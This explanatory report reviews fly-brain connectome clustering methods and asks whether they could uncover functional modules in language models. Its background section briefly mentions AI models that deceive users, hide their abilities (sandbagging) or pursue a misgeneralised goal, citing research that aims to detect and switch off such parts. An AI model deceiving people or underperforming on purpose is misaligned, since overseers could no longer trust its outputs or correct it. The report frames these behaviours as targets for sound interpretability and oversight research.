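# Finding functional modules in neural networks by clustering similar units: what fly-brain mapping methods offer

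## Background: brain cells, network units and three kinds of group

A trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, contains hundreds of thousands of simple computing elements or more. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but they don't assign each element a job, and it is hard to tell afterwards which elements do what. One way to look for order is clustering, in which researchers measure how similar the elements are, sort them into groups, and then check whether the groups mean anything. Neuroscientists who map the brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* do this with nerve cells, and in one study groups formed by cell shape matched some of the brain's known regions. It is still unknown whether the same procedure can find the functional parts of an artificial network.

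Much of the interest in such parts comes from AI safety. Researchers often study a model by choosing a behaviour, such as adding two numbers, and tracing what produces it inside the model. This finds only what somebody thought to look for. A developer who fears that a model deceives its users may have no example of the deception to start from. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected as models outgrow people's understanding of them. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, worries that an agent trained to reach an object that always sits in the same spot may have learned to go to the spot instead, and its training record would look the same either way. A method that lists a network's parts without specifying a behaviour in advance would offer another way to look for such problems.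 *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) aims for a description of that kind, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) applies similar tools to models that hide their abilities. The hope, not yet realised, is to find parts that serve deception or the pursuit of an unwanted goal, which developers could then monitor or switch off.

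### The fly brain as a wiring diagram

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends out its own signal. Signals pass between neurons at contact points called synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published a connectome of the whole brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Automatic detection sometimes reports synapses that do not exist, so the team counts neuron A as connected to neuron B only if at least five synapses run from A to B. This leaves about 2.7 million connections. A newer connectome by Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in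 *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, and contains 166,691 neurons.

The cell bodies of fly neurons lie in a layer near the surface of the brain. Their branches run inward and tangle together, and nearly all the synapses are in this interior. Anatomists divide the interior into regions called neuropils; Dorkenwald and colleagues use 78. No simple list of cells corresponds to a neuropil, because a typical fly neuron has branches in more than one neuropil.

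Some neuropils have well-known functions. The antennal lobe is the first relay for smell, and the lamina and medulla handle vision. Givon and Lazar (2016), in *Neurokernel*, designed software for simulating the fly brain on the premise that it consists of fewer than 50 functional modules, most of them neuropils. They pointed out that most of these regions have a population of local neurons that branch nowhere else, which suggests that these neurons and their synapses largely determine what the region does. This argument is sensible, but it infers function from structure, and anyone who clusters an artificial network by its connections must make the same inference.

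### What a language model consists of

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a long list of numbers that starts as a code for the token itself. As the list passes through a stack of layers, each layer adds to these numbers rather than replacing them. The running total is called the residual stream. *Tracr* (2023) compares it to a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

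Two sorts of component write to the stream. An attention head can read the streams of earlier tokens as well as the current one, so it carries information from place to place in the text. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token's stream at a time, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, and it is a bank of thousands of artificial neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron does the following:

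1. It multiplies every number in the stream by an incoming weight of its own and adds up the results.
2. It passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common one leaves positive sums alone and turns negative sums into zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation.
3. It multiplies its activation by a list of outgoing weights and adds the product to the stream.

For a whole layer this comes to

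$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_1)W_2,$$

where *x* is the stream, σ the nonlinear function, each column of *W*₁ one neuron's incoming weights and each row of *W*₂ one neuron's outgoing weights. Many current models use a variant in which each neuron has two lists of incoming weights and multiplies the two results together.

Attention heads and MLP neurons each add separately to the residual stream, so *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both as basic components. In this report, "unit" means whichever element a study clusters, usually an MLP neuron or an attention head. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each. That makes 458,752 in all, more than three times the number of cells in the fly brain.

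Unlike a brain cell, an MLP neuron has no shape, and its position within its layer has no meaning. It also has no direct connection to neurons in other layers. Signals between them pass through the residual stream, which every other component also writes to, so researchers must calculate a transformer's wiring diagram, for example by comparing what one neuron writes with what another reads. Networks also store more features than they have units, which is called superposition, and a single unit may serve several functions.

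### Alike, linked, or jointly responsible

People use "module" for three kinds of group, which may have different members. Suppose an investigator has the personnel files and telephone records of twenty hospitals. Sorting people by training and daily tasks puts the nurses of all twenty into one group, though most of them have never spoken to one another. Sorting by who telephones whom groups the staff of each hospital together, including surgeons, nurses and cooks who do very different work. Neither method shows who makes a heart operation possible. To learn that, the investigator would have to see what goes wrong when particular people stay at home. The resulting group might include two surgeons, a few nurses and a blood bank across town, but not the cooks.

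The nurses correspond to a **cell type**, a set of neurons with similar shape or wiring, whether or not they connect to one another. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, list 8,453 types in the female brain. They tightened the definition because about a third of the types that earlier researchers had proposed from a partial map could not be reliably found again in the new one. Under their rule, each cell of a type must resemble cells in another fly's brain more closely than it resembles any cell outside the type in its own brain. This guards against groups that exist only in one animal or one data set. Types are useful mainly because they reduce the size of the problem. *Connectivity Is All You Need* describes them as the level of abstraction that makes an otherwise intractable network readable.

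A **community** is a set of nodes in a network linked to one another more strongly than a stated model of chance predicts, like the staff of one hospital. The fly's visual system shows how much communities can differ from cell types. Each eye has about 800 facets, and the wiring behind them repeats in about 800 columns. Each cell of type Mi4 occupies a single column, and together the Mi4 cells cover the visual field with little overlap. Grouping cells by similarity puts the Mi4 cells from all over the eye together, while grouping them by connection would tend to put each Mi4 cell with the differently shaped cells near it.

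A **functional module** is a set of units that together carry out an identifiable function, as shown by what changes when someone removes the set or keeps only that set. This is the group that matters for safety, and the only one of the three defined in terms of what the network does. Filan draws a related distinction between two aspects of modularity, structural separation and functional specialization; finding the first does not establish the second. Researchers also speak of circuits, which the glossary in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes as typically the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour. A search for a circuit therefore usually starts from a behaviour that somebody has already named.

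### Graphs, modularity scores and chance

To search for communities, researchers turn the network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by links that may have weights and directions. *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph of the fly brain in which each node is a neuron and the weight of a link is the number of synapses from one neuron to the other. In Filan's graphs of artificial networks, the nodes are also neurons, and the strength of a link is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons.

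Many divisions of a graph are possible, so a search needs a score. The most familiar is modularity, written *Q*: the share of link weight that falls inside groups, minus the share expected by chance. For a graph without directions,

$$Q = \sum_{C}\left[\frac{m_C}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{K_C}{2m}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The sum runs over the groups. For each group *C*, *m*_C is the weight of the links inside it and *K*_C is the total link weight of its members, which counts links inside the group twice. The total weight in the graph is *m*. The first fraction is the share of link weight inside the group, and the squared fraction is the share that would fall there if links ran at random but every node kept its total weight. The resolution parameter γ is 1 in the standard score.

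For example, suppose there are two trios of friends, where everybody within a trio knows everybody else, and one friendship joins the trios. Six of the seven links lie inside a trio, a share of 0.86. Chance would put half of them there, so *Q* is 0.36. Putting all six people in one group places every link inside it, but chance would do that too, so *Q* is 0. Lowering γ reduces the penalty for large groups, and once γ drops below 2/7, the single group scores higher than the two trios. The choice of γ therefore partly determines the size of the groups. Resolution settings also do not carry over from one score to another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses values from 32 to 1,024, but its formula compares links with a constant instead of with chance.

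Although *Q* already takes chance into account, a high value can still mislead, because the search program picks the best division it can find and even a random graph has some divisions that score well. To see what score chance alone would give, researchers run the same analysis on a randomised version of the data, called a null model. Filan, for example, shuffles the weights within each layer of a network and checks whether the real network divides more cleanly than the shuffled ones.

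How strong a result looks depends heavily on which features of the real network the random graph keeps. Lin and colleagues found that 13.8% of connections from one fly neuron to another are matched by a connection back. That is 858 times the rate in a graph that links pairs of neurons at random, but only 44 times the rate in a random graph where every neuron keeps its number of partners. When the random graph also keeps the observed amount of connectivity between and within neuropils, the observed rate is about seven times higher. The finding holds in all three comparisons, though a weaker one might have held only against the simpler random graphs.

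### Testing a group by removing it

Ablation means switching off chosen units, here by setting their activity to zero, to see what changes. In a language model the thing to watch is the prediction, which is a list of probabilities for every possible next token. The usual measure of how far the list has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *p* is the original prediction and *q* the prediction after ablation, it is

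$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)},$$

summed over all tokens *w*. Identical predictions give zero, and there is no upper limit. For a rough feel of the scale, imagine a model that was certain of one token. A divergence of 0.05 means that the token still has a probability of 95%. At 5 it has fallen below 1%.

Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Zeroing these six on prompts ending in "an" changed the prediction by a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six randomly chosen neurons barely changed most predictions. They then kept the six, plus four neurons that are active on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. The median divergence was 0.053. The six are therefore necessary for the prediction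 on most such prompts, and sufficient in a restricted sense, since the attention heads and the other 26 layers were left intact.

A drop in performance after removing a group of units does not show that the group has a particular function, because some units matter to everything the model does. A fair test also measures which abilities remain intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test with 46 reasoning and language tasks. For each task, the researchers disabled the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to it and ran the model on every other task, for a total of 2,070 pairings. They disabled neurons mainly by replacing their activity with that from a different input, and setting it to zero gave similar results. Performance fell much further on tasks from the same domain than on tasks from other domains, which is good evidence that language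 models contain functional modules in the sense defined above. But the researchers started from named tasks to find these neurons, so the result does not show whether clustering based on the units alone would group the same neurons together.

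## How the fly study recovered brain regions from the shapes of cells

In *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database*, Ching, Cho and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of the fly brain without starting from named tasks. They borrowed the idea from engineers who work out what an unfamiliar computer chip does. Chip designers reuse blocks from earlier designs, so an engineer who recognises a block doesn't have to trace every transistor inside it. Only a few such blocks are known in the fly brain, mainly the systems for vision and smell and a centre for memory. Ching and colleagues therefore assumed that similar neurons could serve identical functions, grouped neurons by similarity, and combined the groups into larger clusters that they call potential modules. This produced 17 clusters, eight of which match known structures.

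### From traced neurons to 154 groups

The neurons came from FlyCircuit, a public database of light-microscope images. Chiang, Lin and colleagues (*Three-Dimensional Reconstruction of Brain-wide Wiring Networks in Drosophila*, 2011) built it by making one or a few neurons glow in each fly's brain, photographing them, and fitting every image to a standard brain, so the database is a composite of many flies. Ching and colleagues used 27,893 of these neurons, 22,505 from females and 5,388 from males, and placed them in one model of a female brain. A skeleton represents each neuron as a list of points in three dimensions, joined by line segments that branch out from the cell body.

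Because the skeletons share a coordinate system, the team could measure how similar two neurons are by how close together their skeletons lie. The similarity of neuron *a* to neuron *b*, written *s*(*a*,*b*), is the fraction of *a*'s points that lie within 10 grid units of any line segment in *b*. The box that holds the brain is 839 units wide, so 10 units is a little over 1% of the box's width.

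This share depends on which neuron comes first. Suppose *a* is a small neuron with 10 points and *b* a larger one with 20, and *a* runs alongside part of *b*. If 9 of *a*'s 10 points lie near *b*, then *s*(*a*,*b*) is 0.9. If only 9 of *b*'s 20 points lie near *a*, then *s*(*b*,*a*) is 0.45. Ching and colleagues take the lower of the two as the mutual similarity:

$$d(a,b) = \min\big(s(a,b),\,s(b,a)\big) = \min(0.9,\,0.45) = 0.45.$$

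Taking the lower value prevents a short neuron from counting as similar to every long neuron that it happens to run beside.

The formula compares position as well as shape, so two neurons of identical form in different parts of the brain score zero. The team made an exception for neurons on opposite sides of the brain, since its two halves are close to mirror images. They also reflected each neuron across the midline, and if the reflected copy scored above 0.8 against another neuron, they used that score.

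The researchers then built a graph with neurons as nodes and links weighted by mutual similarity. To form a group, a user picked a seed neuron and a threshold, and the program collected every neuron it could reach from the seed along links at or above the threshold. In graph terms, this group is a connected component, and its members need not all resemble one another. If *a* resembles *b* and *b* resembles *c*, all three go into the same group, even if *a* and *c* have no points near each other.

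Because of such chains, a low threshold can merge separate groups. Ching and colleagues found no rule for setting it. The user lowered the threshold step by step, inspected each resulting group on a screen, and stopped when the next step would have made the group much larger and changed its shape. The program then removed the group's members from the pool, and the user moved on to another seed. Each group therefore has its own threshold, and the order of the seeds can determine which group a borderline neuron joins.

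Some groups contained neurons whose cell bodies lay in different places. The team split these with *k*-means, which sorts points around a chosen number of centres, and the user again chose the number that looked best. This gave 212 groups. The team then discarded groups with very few neurons and those that were neither symmetric nor in the middle of the brain. This left 154 groups with 23,625 neurons, about 85% of the total. Dropping asymmetric groups makes sense because the brain is symmetric, but it also makes the remaining groups look more like anatomical regions, most of which come in left-right pairs.

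### From groups to 17 clusters

A neuropil contains many different kinds of neuron, so similarity between neurons can't assemble one. For the second stage Ching and colleagues switched to overlap in space. They divided the brain into small cubes, or voxels, and marked every voxel that a neuron's skeleton passes through, together with the block of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels around it. The volume of a group, *v*, is the set of all voxels that its neurons occupy. The weight of the link between groups *i* and *j* is

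$$w(i,j) = \max\left(\frac{|v_i \cap v_j|}{|v_i|},\ \frac{|v_i \cap v_j|}{|v_j|}\right),$$

where the numerator is the number of voxels that the two groups share. This amounts to dividing the shared volume by the volume of the smaller group.

The formula favours large groups. Suppose a group of 1,000 voxels shares 400 of them with a group of 50,000. The shared voxels make up 0.4 of the small group and 0.008 of the large one, and the weight is the larger fraction, 0.4. If the small group also shares 300 voxels with another group of 1,000, both fractions are 0.3, so the small group is tied more strongly to the large group than to the one its own size. The Dice coefficient, which divides twice the shared volume by the sum of the two volumes, would reverse the order, giving 0.016 for the large group and 0.3 for the other small one.

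The team used these weights to compute a maximum spanning tree, a set of links that joins all the groups without forming a loop and has the highest possible total weight. One way to build it is to add links from heaviest to lightest, skipping any that would close a loop. For 154 groups, the tree has 153 links. Groups joined by a heavy link probably belong to the same region, while a light link (here, one with a weight below 0.3) probably runs between two regions. Cutting the light links splits the tree into branches, each of which is a potential module.

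Many groups linked to groups 106 and 107 in the visual system because those two were very large. Ching and colleagues addressed this by restricting which groups outside the visual system could link to them, with an exception for group 66. This restriction is reasonable, but it required knowing which groups were visual, so the clean separation of the visual system from its surroundings is partly a result of that knowledge. Uneven sampling may have made the problem worse. Chiang and colleagues warn that FlyCircuit users can't tell two sister cells from a single cell photographed in two flies. A group can therefore gain members, and some volume, because the same few cells were photographed repeatedly.

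The team made most of the cuts at light links. It chose the rest by hand, using the three-dimensional display. These hand-chosen cuts include the starting points of both clusters that match the lobula, a region of the visual system. The eight matches are listed below.

| Known structure | Neurons in the matching cluster |
|---|---|
| Medulla (vision) | 2,802 |
| Mushroom body (learning and memory) | 1,932 |
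| Antennal lobe (smell) | 1,898 |
| Lobula plate (vision) | 1,557 |
| Lobula (vision), first cluster | 1,528 |
| Lobula (vision), second cluster | 1,410 |
| Ventrolateral protocerebrum (a target of visual neurons) | 1,402 |
| Lateral horn (a target of smell neurons) | 477 |

The eight clusters correspond to seven structures because two of them share the lobula. These eight clusters hold about 56% of the neurons in the 17 clusters. The other nine are named mostly for their location, such as Esophagus95 and Superior64. They include the largest cluster, a dense set of 3,661 neurons in the middle of the brain. The ellipsoid body, a well-studied structure on the midline, did not get its own cluster, and its neurons were placed among the central clusters.

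### How much the match shows

A neuropil is a region of space, and both formulas measure how much space neurons share. The agreement therefore shows that fly neurons concentrate in compartments, since neurons spread evenly through the brain would not have produced such clusters. It also shows that coarse skeletons from a light microscope are enough to locate some of these compartments. It is much weaker evidence for the team's starting assumption. The team used similarity only to form the 154 groups, then joined groups of quite different neurons into the same region because they overlapped. Ching and colleagues did not test whether similar cells do the same thing, as they did not record from any neuron or switch one off.

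Ching and colleagues judged the agreement with known regions by eye. They did not calculate how much of each cluster lies inside its neuropil, or run the procedure on a scrambled brain to see how many matches would occur by chance. Even perfect agreement would leave some doubt about whether the clusters are functional units. Chiang and colleagues point out that anatomists draw regions along visible boundaries, which need not be functional ones. They divided the ventrolateral protocerebrum into two processing units because each half has its own local neurons and long-range connections. Ching and colleagues recovered it as a single cluster, which matches the anatomical map but not the division into processing units.

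A table in the study gives one piece of evidence independent of location. For each cluster, Ching and colleagues counted the neurons labelled through *fruitless*, a gene that shapes male courtship behaviour. These neurons make up about 22% of the data, so a cluster of 1,410 would contain about 310 if they were evenly spread. The second lobula cluster contains none, while the first contains 297. The clustering did not use the labels. The split between the two lobula clusters was made by hand but probably follows a real difference between cells, though differing gene activity does not establish that the cells differ in function.

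Nobody had a correct answer for the layers inside the medulla, so the team's own check there was whether two sets of flies would give the same result. They took the *fruitless* neurons in the medulla cluster, 195 from females and 359 from males, and clustered the two sets separately. This time they set the similarity threshold high enough to produce many small groups, then joined the groups with a maximum spanning tree. The weight between two groups was the highest similarity between any neuron in one and any neuron in the other. Most of this was automatic. Both sexes yielded six main components, and each female component had a male counterpart.

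An accident of one sample would be unlikely to turn up in the other, so this is decent evidence that the procedure is repeatable. But the team matched the components by eye, and they tested only the medulla procedure, which relies on similarity throughout. They did not run this test on the voxel overlaps and hand-picked cuts behind the 17 clusters. The medulla may also be an easy place to find agreement, because it is an early stage of vision, and *Sexual Dimorphism in the Fly Brain* (Cachero, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2010) found that large differences in volume between male and female brains lie mostly in the higher centres.

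The same analysis exposed a weakness in the similarity formula. Some neurons run straight through the layers of the medulla, and the program split them into many small groups that it could not join. Ching and colleagues attribute this to their definition of similarity, and they combined the groups by hand into five components. The likely reason is that neurons running side by side do not occupy the same space, so they score low however much they look alike. The team conclude from how these groups spread over the medulla that its different areas have different functions, which may well be true, but the data do not test it.

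Elsewhere the paper more cautiously presents the method as a cheap way to produce hypotheses, which other researchers can examine with the far more detailed images of an electron microscope. By that standard the study did well, since it reduced more than 20,000 neurons to 17 candidates, several of which were clearly sensible.

### A stricter comparison of shapes

Eight years earlier, Costa, Manton and colleagues (2016), in *NBLAST*, had clustered 16,129 neurons from the same database with a more refined measure of similarity. Their program, also called NBLAST, cuts each neuron into short segments and records the position and direction of each. To compare two neurons, it pairs every segment of the first with the nearest segment of the second and adds up a score for each pair:

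$$S = \sum_i f(d_i,\,|u_i \cdot v_i|), \qquad f = \log_2\frac{p_{\text{match}}}{p_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance between the paired segments, and |*u*ᵢ·*v*ᵢ| is 1 if they run parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. The team calculated *p*(match) by measuring how often each combination of distance and angle occurs between neurons of the same type, using 150 neurons that carry smell signals. For *p*(rand) they used 5,000 random pairs of neurons. A combination that is eight times as common between neurons of the same type as between random pairs adds 3 to the score, and one that is a quarter as common subtracts 2. Ching and colleagues' formula instead has a sharp cutoff, so a point 9.9 units away counts fully but one 10.1 units away doesn't count at all.

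Costa and colleagues had the same problem with neuron size. A large neuron scores low against a small one because many of its segments have no match, while the small one scores high against the large one. They adjusted each score for the size of the neuron and averaged the two directions. For the pair in the earlier example, the mean would be 0.675 and the minimum is 0.45, so the minimum penalizes neurons of unequal size more.

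Costa and colleagues' main advance over the later study was how they checked their results. Some smell neurons take input from a single glomerulus, one of the small round compartments of the antennal lobe, and experts can classify each of these neurons by its glomerulus. Costa and colleagues classified 397 of them by hand into 35 types, then searched the entire database for each neuron's closest match. The match was of the same type 97.6% of the time. They also clustered 214 of the neurons without labels, and the program grouped all neurons of the same type together, with three exceptions. The two experts classifying by hand needed three rounds of discussion to do better.

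The 214 neurons exclude those from DL2, one part of the antennal lobe. The DL2 neurons had supplied the examples for the scoring formula, so leaving them out makes the test fairer. They made up 182 of the 397 neurons, which shows how unevenly FlyCircuit samples the brain.

Costa and colleagues clustered the whole database with affinity propagation, which picks a real neuron to represent each cluster and does not require the user to fix the number of clusters beforehand. This gave 1,052 clusters, and the subset they examined by hand closely matched the types that experts recognise. These clusters are the counterpart of Ching and colleagues' 154 groups, not of their 17 regions. The two counts differ greatly even though both studies drew on the same database and the later study had more neurons.

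This is partly because neither data set contains a natural number of groups. Besides affinity propagation, Costa and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which merges neurons into a tree that the user then cuts at some height to form groups. They found no height that suited all families of neurons, so they cut at heights from 0.7 to 2, depending on the family. They warn that any way of choosing the number of types relies on prior assumptions about biology.

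Later work on whole connectomes shows that a good measure of similarity does not guarantee reliable groups. Schlegel and colleagues used NBLAST to compare neurons from two flies' brains and estimated that 99% of the neurons in the first have a close match in the second. Even so, the team failed to find a third of the earlier cell types, which were mostly defined by shape. Often this was because several very similar types blended into one another, so no boundary between them held up in a second animal. Connected components also follow such chains of similar cells, and a person who picks thresholds by eye has to decide where to break them.

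NBLAST groups neurons well in the central part of the fly brain but badly in the optic lobes, where most of the neurons are. *Connectivity Is All You Need* reports that a standard clustering method applied to NBLAST scores put fewer than 10% of the neurons in one optic lobe into the right type. Cells of one type, such as Mi4, occupy separate columns there, so they get low similarity scores because NBLAST compares neurons by position as well as shape. Costa and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested mapping all such neurons onto a single standard column before comparing them. Clustering neurons by their wiring also avoids the problem.

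### Regions from gene activity

Ching and colleagues' matches are less impressive than they look, because a brain region is itself a region of space. Panser, Tirian and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Segmentation of Drosophila Neural Compartments Using GAL4 Expression Data Reveals Novel Visual Pathways*, avoided this problem by leaving position out of the calculation. They used thousands of fly strains, each carrying a DNA fragment that switches on a glowing marker in some cells. For every voxel in a chosen part of the brain, they listed the strains that glow there. They then measured the similarity of two voxels by the overlap between their lists, using the Dice coefficient. If 40 strains glow at one voxel, 60 at another, and 30 at both, the similarity is 2 × 30 / 100, or 0.6.

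The team then sorted the voxels into 60 clusters. They had predicted that, if the method worked, the clusters would be compact, even though the program had no information about distance. The clusters would also be symmetric, match known anatomical structures, and reappear in a second collection of strains. In the antennal lobe, the clusters were compact, and many coincided with hand-outlined glomeruli. The second collection gave similar results. A few glomeruli were split in two, which is unsurprising with 60 clusters and 43 outlined glomeruli.

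The compactness of the clusters is not very informative by itself, because a single nerve branch runs through many neighbouring voxels and makes the same strains glow in all of them. The agreement on boundaries is harder to explain this way. Panser and colleagues also used the clusters to explore a less familiar area that receives signals from the optic lobes. They followed up clusters there with new images of the cells involved and their synapses, and identified target areas for 25 types of visual neuron, 14 of them new. Each time they repeated the clustering with different random starting points, it recovered at least 23 of the 25 targets or tracts associated with these types.

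Of the three studies, this one provides the strongest evidence about regions, because gene activity matched anatomy when it might not have. However, the researchers chose which part of the brain to divide, so in the antennal lobe they recovered subdivisions of a region whose outline they had supplied. Some clusters were bundles of nerve fibres, and others had no identifiable counterpart. Although Panser and colleagues call the clusters predictions of functional units, their experiments confirmed the units' anatomy but not their function.

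### Neurons that belong to more than one region

Panser and colleagues clustered places in the brain (voxels), so they did not have to assign each neuron to a single cluster, which is a difficulty for anyone who clusters fly neurons. They stress that a cluster of voxels is not a cell type, because many cells run through several clusters and on into distant parts of the brain. Ching and colleagues, by contrast, had to put every neuron they kept into exactly one cluster.

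The structure of insect neurons makes them hard to assign to brain regions. Anatomists assign a mammalian neuron to the region that contains its cell body, but in the fly, cell bodies lie outside the neuropils. Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025), in *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, explain that the cell body, the branches that receive signals and the branches that send them are usually in different places, so the neuron doesn't belong to any single region. Each of its synapses, however, has a definite location.

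Chiang and colleagues found that only about 26% of the neurons they mapped were local to a single processing unit. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that most neurons in the female connectome have synapses in fewer than four neuropils, but a single region label is still wrong for a neuron that spans two or three. For example, more than 8,000 neurons carry signals from the optic lobes into the central brain, and assigning them to just one of those regions hides the fact that they connect the two.

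The neurons in group 66 of Ching and colleagues' tree reach into the antennal lobe, and the group has light links to groups in six different clusters, including those for the medulla, the antennal lobe and the ventrolateral protocerebrum. It was also the group that the team exempted when they restricted links to the visual system. It became the root of a cluster called Center, one of the nine without a known counterpart. The light links suggest that group 66 connects several regions, but the procedure has no category for such groups, so it made the group a separate region.

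To map the connections between brain regions, Dorkenwald and colleagues divided neurons that span several regions among them. They gave each neuron a total weight of one and split it according to where the neuron's synapses lie. For example, a neuron that receives 80% of its input in the medulla and 20% in the lobula, and sends all its output to the ventrolateral protocerebrum, adds 0.8 to the medulla's connection with that region and 0.2 to the lobula's. This method needs an existing map of the regions, so it can't discover them, but it allows a neuron to belong to more than one.

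## Deciding what to look for: cells wired alike or cells wired together

Researchers can also group the neurons in a connectome by their connections, without using shape or position. This approach carries over better to artificial networks, whose units have no shape. But a single wiring diagram supports several quite different groupings, and researchers have to choose among them.

In a hypothetical diagram of eight cells, A1 and A2 each connect to B1 and B2, while C1 and C2 each connect to D1 and D2. There are no other connections. A search for cells wired alike groups A1 with A2, B1 with B2, C1 with C2, and D1 with D2, because the cells in each pair have exactly the same partners. A search for cells wired together finds two sets of four, the A cells with the B cells and the C cells with the D cells, because every connection runs inside one of these sets.

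The modularity score *Q* is higher for the sets of four than for the pairs. All eight links fall inside the sets of four, where half would be expected by chance, so *Q* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. None of the links falls inside a pair, where a quarter would be expected by chance, so *Q* for the four pairs is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. A program that maximises *Q* will therefore never return the pairs, even though they show perfectly which cells are wired alike.

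"Wired alike" is also ambiguous, because it can mean having the same partners or having partners of the same kind. A1 and C1 share no partners, but each sends to two cells that only receive, so they are alike in the second sense. By that standard, all four senders belong together, as do all four receivers. The difference matters in the fly's visual system, where two Mi4 cells in distant columns connect to different individual cells of the same types.

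| What the members share | Groups | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| The same partners | A1 A2 / B1 B2 / C1 C2 / D1 D2 | −0.25 |
| The same kinds of partner | A1 A2 C1 C2 / B1 B2 D1 D2 | −0.5 |
| Links to one another | A1 A2 B1 B2 / C1 C2 D1 D2 | 0.5 |

### Cells wired alike

Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, grouped the neurons of a fly larva by their partners. The larva's brain is far smaller than the adult's, and the team's map has 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. To compare neurons they used spectral embedding, which compresses the full table of connections. Each neuron gets a short list of numbers for its outputs, *x*, and another for its inputs, *y*. The method chooses these numbers so that the product of neuron *i*'s output list and neuron *j*'s input list comes as close as possible to the strength of the connection from *i* to *j*:

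$$A_{ij} \approx x_i \cdot y_j.$$

Neurons with the same partners get the same lists, whether or not they connect to each other. In the eight-cell diagram, A1 and A2 would be at one point and C1 and C2 at another.

The team then fitted bell-shaped clouds to the points. If two clouds described a set of neurons better than one, after a penalty for the added complexity, the program split the set and repeated the test on each half. It left small sets whole, with a cutoff of 32 neurons, and stopped after eight levels of splitting. This gave 93 types, nested inside larger groups. Both limits affect the count, so it partly reflects how much detail the team wanted.

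The program had no information about shape, yet cells in the same cluster looked alike, with an average NBLAST similarity of 0.80 against 0.5 expected by chance. Neurons with similar known functions also usually fell into the same cluster or related ones. Winding and colleagues say their method suits neuron types better than densely connected processing modules. They give the example of the neurons that carry smell signals out of the antennal lobe, which work as parallel channels and need few connections among themselves. Many of the 93 clusters did have strong internal connections, though, so a cluster can be both a neuron type and a densely connected module.

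Clustering neurons by shared partners could put a neuron on the left side of the brain and its mirror image on the right in separate, one-sided groups, because their individual partners are largely different. Winding and colleagues therefore embedded the two sides separately, aligned the results, and averaged the coordinates of each left-right pair. Most pairs were already close together before the averaging, but the clustering could not have separated them afterwards, so their being in the same group is not a finding.

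NTAC (Neuronal Type Assignment from Connectivity), the program that *Connectivity Is All You Need* introduces, avoids the problem by comparing kinds of partner. In its simpler mode, a person labels some neurons with their types, and the program labels the rest:

1. It gives every unlabelled neuron the same arbitrary label.
2. For each neuron, it counts the synapses sent to each type and received from each type, going by the current labels. With *k* types, this makes 2*k* counts.
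3. It compares the counts of each unlabelled neuron with those of every hand-labelled one and copies the label of the closest match.
4. It repeats the counting and relabelling, usually for 10 to 15 rounds.

"Closest" here means the smallest Jaccard distance. For two neurons with counts *u* and *v*,

$$D_J(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(u_i, v_i)}{\sum_i \max(u_i, v_i)}.$$

Suppose someone labels A1, B1, C1 and D1 as types a, b, c and d, and the program initially labels the other four cells type a. A2 sends one synapse to type b (B1) and one to type a (B2, which has the wrong label). A1 has the same counts, so its distance from A2 is 0. C1 sends one synapse to type d and one to type a. It has one count in common with A2 out of three, so its distance from A2 is 2/3. A2 takes its label from A1, and the other three cells also get the right label in the first round.

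NTAC can also run without labels. It starts with all neurons in one group and adds groups one at a time. At each step it looks for the neuron that, as the centre of a new group, would most reduce the total distance between the neurons' counts and the median counts of their groups. It then reruns the labelling procedure with one representative per group. On the eight-cell diagram this would separate senders from receivers. Further splits would gain nothing because all four senders would have identical counts, so the program needs labels to tell A cells from C cells.

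With 2% of neurons labelled, NTAC correctly typed more than 95% of the neurons in the fly's visual system. A classifier based on NBLAST correctly typed less than 50% in one optic lobe, even with 35% labelled. In the central brain, the two methods were about equally accurate. NTAC reached 87% there, but with 80% of the neurons labelled, because many types have only a few members and the program needs at least one example of each.

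The results without labels are the relevant ones for artificial networks, because nobody has a list of types to begin with. Without labels, NTAC was about 70% accurate in the visual system. The team measured this by pairing each group with a known type so that the total overlap was as large as possible. They also set the maximum number of groups to the true number of types, which somebody studying a new network would not know. The groupings with the best fit were also close to the most accurate, so a researcher without the right answers could use the fit to choose among groupings. But when a standard method clustered cells by shape, using NBLAST similarities, its accuracy fell as its own score improved.

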